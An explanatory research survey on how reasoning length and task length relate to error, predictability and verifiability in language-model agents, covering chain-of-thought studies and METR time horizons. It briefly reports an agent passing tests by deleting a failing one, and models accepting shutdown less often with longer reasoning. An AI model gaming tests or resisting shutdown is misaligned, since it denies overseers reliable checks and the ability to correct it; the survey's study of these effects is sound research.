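# Effects of reasoning length on error, predictability and verifiability in language-model agents

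## What counts as length, error, predictability and verifiability

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and other software carries them out. The model usually writes out some reasoning before each action. Both the reasoning and the series of actions vary in length, from one remark before a single search to many pages of reasoning spread over hundreds of commands. Engineers who build agents have to decide how much of each to allow. Researchers use "length" and "horizon" to refer to several different quantities, and some apparent disagreements between studies are only differences in what they measured.

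### From tokens to agents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same prompt gives different results. One unusual token early on changes the text that every later probability depends on.

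The temperature setting controls how much randomness the software allows. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but repeated attempts can still differ. This is because computer arithmetic rounds differently depending on the order of the operations, and that order can change with how many other requests a server is handling. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, at zero temperature wherever the provider offered the setting. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five attempts.

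A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Researchers still disagree about why it helps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, the written facts and intermediate results help because later tokens depend on them. In the other, extra tokens help whatever their content, because they allow more computation before the model answers or acts.

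Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to write the kinds of text that earned a reward. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) notes that early examples such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 often wrote tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

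An agent is a model wrapped in a program, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model gives a final output or the harness stops it. A run is one complete attempt, from instruction to final output. A step is one unit of progress that can be right or wrong. In an agent's run, a step is usually one tool call, and in a calculation it is usually one line, but studies differ in the unit they count.

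### Five lengths of one bug fix

Suppose a web shop shows the wrong delivery date on orders placed near midnight, and its owner gives an agent the problem, the code and a set of automated tests. The "length" of the agent's work could refer to at least five quantities. The values below are invented but plausible.

| Quantity | What it counts | Value for this bug | What could change it and leave the rest alone |
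|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | Tokens of chain of thought before one action | 400 tokens | A higher "effort" setting on the model |
| Number of steps | Tool calls in the run | 30 calls | A model that finds the faulty file sooner |
| Task length | Time a skilled human would need | 2 hours | A harder bug that happens to yield to the same 30 calls |
| Planning horizon | Steps worked out before acting and seeing the result | 1 step | An instruction to plan ten calls ahead |
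| Training horizon | How far ahead the outcomes lie that training rewarded | The end of the run | New training that rewards fixes still in place a month later |

If the owner raises the effort setting and the model writes 4,000 tokens before each action, the run grows from 12,000 tokens of reasoning to 120,000, but it may still have 30 steps and the bug is still a two-hour bug. We also learn little from the total alone. An agent that writes 400 tokens before each of 30 actions writes as much as one that writes 4,000 before each of three, but the second has only three chances to find out from the code that it was mistaken.

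Task length causes the most confusion because of a widely quoted figure, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time it takes a person, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, the non-profit that devised the measure, explains that it reflects how difficult a task is, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error, and they look up less. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

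Task length counts only serial work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. METR gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the code, so a programmer who already knows it might fix a "two-hour" bug in twenty minutes. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes, then climbs steadily for longer tasks.

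Other researchers use "horizon" for a count of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. This is a property of the task and can differ considerably from the number of steps in a particular run. For example, an agent that keeps reopening the wrong file may take 200 steps on a bug that needed eight. The paper also distinguishes both from context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A harness can handle a very long task with a short context by summarising the earlier steps and discarding the originals, though this risks losing an important detail.

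*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines the planning horizon as the number of steps planned before tool execution, a definition that software can apply directly. With a single-step horizon, the model chooses each call after reading the previous result. With a full horizon, it writes the entire sequence of calls first, and the harness executes it, returning to the model only if something fails. A run of a thousand steps can therefore have a planning horizon of one throughout.

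The training horizon is set during training, by how far past an action developers look when they reward it. If they reward each action separately, on whether it looked sensible by itself, the horizon is one step. If they reward the model when the tests pass at the end, the horizon is a whole run. They could also wait to learn whether customers complained in the following quarter, which would make the horizon months long. The shop owner can't change the horizon through the harness settings. It also doesn't determine how long the agent works on a task, which can be a very long run after training on immediate results or a one-line answer after training on distant ones.

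### Wrong, surprising, opaque, uncheckable

A run-level error is a final output that fails the task's standard, and the error rate is the share of runs with such an output. Errors in single steps are a separate count. The agent in the shop might edit the wrong file, see a test fail, undo the edit and finish correctly. That run contains a wrong step but no run-level error.

Predictability concerns whether someone who knows the agent can tell beforehand if it will fail, and how. The error rate doesn't measure this because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They run every task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, and average over tasks. An agent that always solves one half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 1. An agent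 with an even chance on every task has the same accuracy, but its score approaches 0 as the number of runs grows (with only five runs per task, it would average about 0.2 by chance). A user could learn which tasks not to give an agent only if it failed consistently, like the first one.

Real agents are consistent on some tasks and not on others. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded on only some runs of the rest. A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake.

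Rabanser and colleagues call this repeatability "consistency" and use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. This includes both calibration and the ability to distinguish successes from failures. An agent that reports 50% confidence on every task and succeeds on half of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the failures. This report uses "predictability" more broadly, to cover both repeatable behaviour and informative confidence.

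Explainability is how well a person can follow why a system produced a given output. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) lists it separately from predictability. A chain of thought can read like a plausible explanation yet leave out what determined the model's answer. Researchers therefore also consider monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes and does.

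Verifiability is how easily and reliably a checker can establish that a piece of work is correct. The shop's tests take almost no effort to run, but an agent could pass them by deleting the one that fails. METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs for this kind of behavior.

An agent's output can have one of these properties without the others. An agent that reads "03/04" as the fourth of March for every British customer makes the same error each time, so the error is predictable, easy to explain, and probably fixable with one line of code. A program that splits a very large number into two factors may find them through a search that nobody could follow, but anyone can confirm the result by multiplying. Advice on which research project to fund can come with clear reasons and still be uncheckable for years. Progress has been uneven between work that is easy to check and work that is not.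 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

Verifiability also affects how much error and unpredictability matter. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in one run out of five, at random. With trustworthy tests, the owner can run it five times and keep whatever passes, which yields a working fix about two times in three. Without tests, the owner has five candidate patches and no easy way to choose between them. METR observes that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is poor are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

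### Why long reasoning and wrong answers occur together

Most studies of reasoning length start from a pattern in observational data that is easy to misread. Models reason longer on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so length and error will rise together even if longer reasoning does no harm.

When harder questions get longer answers, long answers can have a higher error rate than short ones even if the extra reasoning helps. For example, a model might answer 100 easy questions in about 500 tokens each and get 95 right, then answer 100 hard ones in about 5,000 tokens each and get 40 right. If an engineer concludes that length causes the errors and caps reasoning at 500 tokens, the model might get only ten of the hard questions right.

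Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Feng and colleagues collected 16 chains of thought per question from each of ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and compared each chain's length with the average for its question. For most of the models, shorter chains were still more often correct. However, a bad start could explain both the errors and the extra length, because a model that happens to begin with a poor approach will backtrack and try again.

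Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired answers to the same question that a second language model had classified as following the same plan. The longer answer in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one. For one small reasoning model, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but the association nearly disappeared with the plan held fixed. In pooled results from 13 independently trained reasoning models on a set of mathematics problems, the longer answers were correct only half a percentage point less often than the shorter ones. This is good evidence against the idea that wordiness in itself makes answers less accurate. It cannot show whether longer reasoning helps a model replace a poor plan with a better one, because the pairing excludes those cases.

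Experiments that edit the reasoning text directly give better evidence of causation. Feng and colleagues took chains that had led to wrong answers, cut out the abandoned branches, and had the models continue. Accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that failed attempts left in the text interfere with later reasoning, a more specific problem than length. Wang and Reid rewrote chains in terse and wordy versions with the same content and found that the wordy ones typically scored one to four percentage points higher. A weakness of edited text is that the model would not have written it. In a pilot check of 335 wordy rewrites, the first token of every rewrite differed from what the model would have produced.

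*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy barely varies with reasoning length on questions that are easy for a model or that it can hardly ever solve. The relation appears mainly on questions the model sometimes gets right, so the relation averaged over a whole test depends on how many of those questions the test contains.

In agent runs, too, a link between length and failure does not show that length causes failure. Rabanser and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models and many of Anthropic's Claude models took more actions on harder tasks, so long runs would be expected to fail more often even if later steps were as reliable as early ones. The task may have been hard, the run may have gone wrong early and become long as a result, or the accumulated length may have made later steps worse. The cause matters because a fresh start might rescue a run that went wrong early,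 whereas a step limit does not make a hard task easier.

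## How the length of reasoning affects the accuracy of one answer

A model usually answers a question more accurately if it reasons a little first. In many experiments, accuracy falls again when the reasoning becomes very long, so a graph of accuracy against length looks like an upside-down U. Some reasoning helps because a hard problem is easier to solve in pieces. The later fall is harder to interpret, because long reasoning can cause mistakes or merely accompany them.

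### Easier steps, but more of them

Adding seven numbers in one go is harder than adding them one at a time and writing down each total. But every total is also another chance to miscopy a digit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They consider a task of *T* operations, such as additions, which a model splits evenly into *N* steps. At any step the model may set up the wrong sub-problem, for example by leaving out a number. The probability of such a slip is *T*/*C*, where *C* is the size of the largest task that training prepared the model for. The model may also set up the right sub-problem and get it wrong, with probability *T*/(*NM*). Here *M* is the model's ability, roughly the most operations it can handle in one step. The final answer is right only if every step is, so the accuracy is

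*A*(*N*) = α × ((1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*)))ᴺ

where α is a constant that does not depend on the number of steps. Suppose that α is 1, that *T* is half of *M*, and that the slip rate *T*/*C* is 0.002.

| Steps (*N*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 50% |

Two steps bring most of the gain. Splitting the task further makes each sub-answer less likely to be wrong but adds more of them, so the combined risk from wrong sub-answers soon levels off. Without slips, accuracy would rise slowly towards 61% and never fall, so the slips cause the whole decline. Because the slip rate is so low, the decline is slow, and a model that takes five times as many steps as it should loses only three percentage points.

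Wu and colleagues derive the best number of steps exactly. When slips are rare, it is close to (*T*/*M*) divided by the square root of twice the slip rate, which gives 8 here. If the model could handle twice as many operations per step, the best number would fall to 4 and accuracy would rise to 77%. If the task doubled in size instead, slips would also become twice as common, and the best number would rise to 12, with an accuracy of 34%. The best number of steps therefore grows more slowly than the task, so each step should include more operations on a harder task.

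The researchers tested these predictions on small GPT-2 models trained to do sums, using a marker in the prompt to set how many additions each step covered. On problems with 24 additions, one model got 96% right in five steps, 89% in 12 and 68% in 24. This is good evidence that length itself can reduce accuracy, because the researchers set the length, so the model's difficulty with a problem could not have affected it. As predicted, deeper networks did best with fewer steps than shallower ones.

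Wu and colleagues also used ordinary language models to generate 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to four for one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose the best length after seeing the scores.

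The formula also treats every wrong step as final, although reasoning models often correct themselves. Wu and colleagues do not model these corrections separately. If a model corrected nine out of ten wrong steps, its effective error rate per step would be a tenth as high and its best length would be about three times as long, ignoring the steps spent on checking.

### A rival derivation

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) arrive at a similar curve without assuming a slip rate. They treat reasoning as a series of choices. If a question has 4,096 possible answers, a model can pick one directly or make four successive choices among eight options each. They argue that the error in a choice among *m* options grows as *m* to the power 2/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. The total error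 is at most the sum of the errors at each choice.

When *d* = 4, a choice among *m* options contributes an error of √*m* in arbitrary units. Picking directly from 4,096 answers gives an error of 64. Splitting the task into four choices among eight options gives a total error of 4 × √8, or about 11, while twelve choices between two options give 12 × √2, or about 17. Splitting reduces the total error until each choice is among about *e* to the power *d*/2 options (7.4 here), and splitting further increases it. A question with only four possible answers is better answered directly, because one choice among four gives an error of 2, while two choices between two give 2.8.

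The best number of choices is 2/*d* times the natural logarithm of the number of possible answers. Like the formula of Wu and colleagues, this implies that stronger models do best with shorter chains. Nadgir and colleagues reason that a more capable model captures more of a task's structure, which raises *d*. They tie the value of a long chain to the number of possible answers, whereas Wu and colleagues tie it to the number of operations the task needs.

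An experiment by Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, bears on this difference. They used puzzles such as following objects through a series of swaps, and varied the number of sequential updates separately from the number of states to track. For each model, they found the response length at which accuracy peaked. Across 11 models, that length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of updates and only 0.23 with the number of states. This favours counting operations, though the number of states is not quite the same as the number of possible answers. The peaks are weaker evidence. Most of the models ran at zero temperature, so short and long responses came largely from different puzzles, some of which may have been harder than others.

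The pattern still had some practical use. When Lee and colleagues predicted the best length for new puzzles and kept only answers close to that length, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96.3% to 97.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary how long Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about mathematics problems, and errors were usually lowest at intermediate lengths. On the hardest group of problems they found no clear best length, and they write that the results do not definitively prove that one exists. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes another explanation for the decline in accuracy, that errors come from the model's limited attention capacity and not from the difficulty of the sub-tasks.

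### Short and long answers to the same question

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using grade-school and competition mathematics tests. They ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest. Accuracy peaked at the shortest response in one of the four combinations of model and test, at the second-shortest in two, and at the fourth-shortest in one, and then declined. The shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions. They capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which may exaggerate the decline, since a response cut off at the limit may not include a final answer.

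*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids that problem by leaving out unfinished chains and still finds a large difference. Taking the shortest chain for each question, rather than a random one, raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. Taking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests.

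*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sampled 50 chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 on each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and sorted the chains for each problem into five groups by length. Accuracy rose with length and then fell, both on several individual problems and on average over all 30. The model also multiplied pairs of whole numbers. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12, however long it reasoned. Only for the sizes in between did accuracy rise and then fall as the reasoning got longer.

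This matches the finding in *To Think or Not to Think* that length matters mainly on questions a model sometimes gets right. In that experiment, three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered mathematics questions many times. On questions they solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, answers were most often correct when they were about as long as the average correct answer to the same question, or slightly shorter. Measuring length against that average helps to produce this peak. If wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones, accuracy will tend to be highest near the average correct length.

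The same researchers rewarded a model for brevity as well as correctness. At first its answers became shorter without losing accuracy, but with more training the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. When the researchers rewarded longer answers, the models increasingly repeated themselves. It is evidently hard to teach a model the best length for each question with a simple bonus or penalty.

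Models can also stop too soon. Su and colleagues tested two models on competition problems, and one of them wrote less on the harder problems. It wrote about 5,850 tokens on problems that neither model ever solved, and about 6,650 on problems that it sometimes solved but the other never did.

Some problems need very long reasoning. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) presents Delethink, a method in which a model reasons in chunks and carries only a short piece of text from one to the next. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each of 30 AIME problems, with up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. With very long reasoning, the model reliably solved several problems that it rarely solved with shorter reasoning, although it did not improve on others. If an engineer set a token limit based on average accuracy at each length, the model would no longer reliably solve those several problems.

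### Could confusion cause both the length and the error?

These comparisons may still be confounded, because a bad start can make an attempt both long and wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes kept trying a wrong approach until it gave up. In other chains, the model found the right answer, mistakenly rejected it while checking, and finished with a different one. Stopping earlier would have helped only the chains that had already reached the right answer.

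Experimental designs differ in how well they deal with this objection.

| How researchers vary length | Could harder questions explain the result? | Could a confused attempt explain it? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort all answers to a test by length | Yes | Yes | |
| Compare answers to the same question | No | Yes | |
| Compare answers that also follow the same plan | No | Much less easily | Leaves out cases where reasoning changes the plan |
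| Cut one chain at many points and ask for an answer at each | No | No | The model would not normally answer there |
| Set a budget before the model starts | No | No | The instruction may change more than the length |

*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as length rose across 960 answers to AIME problems from a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the extra computation is largely unproductive. But this is the least informative kind of result, because the comparison mixes easier and harder problems, and difficulty alone could produce the pattern.

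Wang and Reid paired answers that followed the same plan and found that length had almost no effect on accuracy in most reasoning models. But longer answers were about two points more accurate for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models on competition mathematics, and about eight points more accurate for Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model, on grade-school problems. They also had a second model label the extra text in the longer answers without being told which answer was correct. Restating or elaborating on a point was unrelated to which answer was correct, but checking a result, or testing it by substituting it back into the problem, was more common when the longer answer was the correct one.

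Researchers can also measure accuracy at different points in the same chain of reasoning. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 16 chains for each question from six open models and cut each chain about every 256 tokens. At every cut, they had the model give 16 answers based on the reasoning so far. The questions covered mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and accuracy at the end was nine points below that maximum.

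The nine-point loss is an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. An average chain had about 32 cut points, each scored on 16 answers. If the true accuracy were 50% at every point, the highest score would still be about 75%, and the end of the chain would appear to be 25 points worse. The overestimate is largest on questions where the model's answers vary most. This may partly explain why the apparent loss was 17 points on the multiple-choice science questions and under two on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

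The more reliable finding is that most late stretches of reasoning left accuracy unchanged. When accuracy did change, gains were more common early in the chain, and losses became relatively more common later. Much of the reasoning on MATH-500 was unnecessary (79% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked), but it did little to lower accuracy.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for chains of reasoning that reached a correct answer and then lost it. They worked mainly with models that reason about images, and had each model answer after every line of its reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly ten points, but no real system could do this, because it would need to know the correct answer already. Some of the lost answers may also have been lucky early guesses. Caldarella and colleagues argue that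 if guessing alone explained the losses, they would be more common on multiple-choice questions, whereas models lost correct answers on 11% of those and on 24% of questions without answer options.

They also sorted 4,842 of these chains by the kind of mistake that led to the wrong answer. Faulty logic and misreadings of the image were the most common, and calculation errors were rare. The models tended to reinterpret a problem they had already solved, rather than make the random arithmetic slips that the simple formula suggests.

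### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every length, so they built tasks designed to cause failures. Their results show that the effect exists but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

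They varied length in two ways. First, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token budget. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings. Second, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. This second method is open to the objection about confused attempts.

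The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, both when the researchers set the amount of reasoning and when they ranked answers by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as reasoning got longer, but only when the researchers ranked answers by length. This larger drop could have occurred because the model reasoned for longer when it was confused. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning and made the irrelevant material computer code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with more reasoning, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose.

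OpenAI's models instead made mistakes on trivial questions disguised as famous puzzles. Gema and colleagues described the birthday paradox, for example, and then asked how many rooms the description mentioned. The models recognised the puzzle and applied the complicated solution they had learned for it. Adding more irrelevant text helped o3, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

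Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict grades less well. Showing it eight or 16 students with their actual grades largely solved the problem at every reasoning length. Without these examples, the model lacked evidence about which habits mattered, and more reasoning could not provide it.

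The researchers also used logic puzzles in which the model must combine many clues to work out who lives where. When they set no budget for reasoning length, longer answers were less accurate for all the models. In many of these answers, the model tested one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions that were already sound. When the researchers set a budget, the decline was much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered. Confusion probably explains a good part of the decline on these puzzles.

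Finally, the models were asked how they felt about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

The counting task gives the strongest evidence that more reasoning can cause errors, because Opus 4's accuracy fell when researchers asked it to reason more. But the instruction to think very hard may itself have lowered accuracy, by suggesting that the question was difficult and prompting the model to look for complications it would otherwise have ignored.

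### How much to reason before a tool call

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an agent's ordinary work. In each of 200 tasks, a model received a request and two to four software functions, and had to choose one function and fill in its inputs. Qi told the model to reason within a budget of 0, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, stopped it at the limit and then asked for the function call. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in long reasoning.

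| Token budget | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Function not on the list | Right function, wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 38.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% | 23.5% |

(In the few remaining cases, the output contained no readable function call.)

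A sentence or so of reasoning almost eliminated wrong choices of function, because the model usually named a suitable one straight away. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it often switched to another function or made one up. For instance, after a long passage about weather data, it called a function for photosynthesis. When reasoning lengths were tested at smaller intervals, accuracy was highest at 8 to 16 tokens.

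Qi then tried a prompt that made the model name a function first and list its main inputs. This produced the same 64% accuracy as free reasoning with 32 tokens, and the model no longer invented functions. If naming the function early helps, a developer can ask for that directly instead of searching for the best token budget.

Accuracy also declined in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is more than four times as large as the smallest model. It scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, also did best with 32 tokens, but with longer budgets it stayed above its score without reasoning. A likely reason is that at the 256-token budget it stopped by itself before the limit on 68% of tasks, while the Qwen model always kept writing until the software cut it off.

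These numbers may not apply to current agents. Reasoning models learn during training to write long chains of reasoning and to end them, so 256 tokens of reasoning may not make them less accurate. The tasks were also short and self-contained. The small Qwen model needed no reasoning for more than half of the tasks it could solve with at least one of the six budgets. An agent that must work out why a test fails before choosing its next command has more to reason about.

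Evidence from newer models is limited. The October 2026 test by Guan and colleagues used six models released in 2025, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. Both theories predict that the best reasoning length for a fixed task gets shorter as models improve, so a frontier model of late 2026 might need even less reasoning than these models before a simple tool call. Developers can easily check this by running the same tool calls at several effort settings and comparing the errors.

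## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can make a mistake at each tool call. Fixing the web shop's delivery dates takes 30 calls in a row, and a bigger job may take hundreds. The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole task is to multiply together its chances of getting each step right.

### If every step is equally reliable

Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only if every step is correct. The probability of success after *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. With a step accuracy of 99%, the agent completes the 30-call bug fix 74% of the time. Solving for *t* gives the length of task that the agent completes with probability *s*:

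*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy (*p*) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

People draw two lessons from this formula. One is that errors compound. An agent with 99% step accuracy finishes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. The other is that small gains in step accuracy let agents complete much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten errors, so the agent can finish tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. An engineer who compared agents with these two accuracies on 50 single steps would probably not notice the difference.

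Both lessons depend on two assumptions. The first is that step accuracy stays constant, so the 500th step is no more likely to fail than the first. If accuracy drops from 99% to 98% halfway through a 100-step task, the success rate falls from 37% to 22%. The second is that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents probably break both assumptions. Declining accuracy lowers the success rate while correcting mistakes raises it, so we can't use the formula alone to work out how quickly success falls with length and need to measure it on tasks of many different lengths.

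### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements use human time instead of steps, which avoids the problem that two agents may take very different numbers of steps on the same task. For most of its tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of its contractors' successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

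*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time a task takes, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h*/4 and a third of the time on tasks of length 2*h*.

The 50% horizon is several times longer than the 80% horizon. METR's first paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% (Ord 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). For GPT-5 they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to a forum post (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A refit of METR's data gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, or about 11 hours, and the slope of its curve implies an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes (Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The ratio between the two horizons grew from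 about four to about ten across these models, though the estimates for the newest model are the noisiest.

Time-horizon estimates for the latest models are noisy because the older tasks have become too easy. If an agent succeeds at almost every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, which is its 50% horizon. When METR (2026) released its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite in January, the suite already had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. In May, when METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview,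 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR published its newest results on November 20 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first paper found a doubling time of seven months. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

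The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the same factor, and that factor were as large as the usual difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Errors in the human times matter most for long tasks because, as Cotra points out, more of those times are guesses.

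The same multiple of human time can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian found that difficulty is flat between two and thirty minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A horizon measured on METR's tasks may not apply to other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

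### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The success rate at each task length is easier to measure than how failures build up within one task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, describes this buildup with the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step or minute given no failure so far. The hazard helps an operator decide when to check an agent's work. If it falls during a run, an agent that has worked for nine hours of a ten-hour task without failing will probably finish, so interrupting it would be a waste. If it rises, the ninth hour is a good time to check.

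Ord proposed in 2025 that the hazard is constant for each minute of human work. This is the *p*ᵗ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its half-life of 59 minutes, would have a hazard of about 1.2% per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both that and an equal amount of work on Tuesday.

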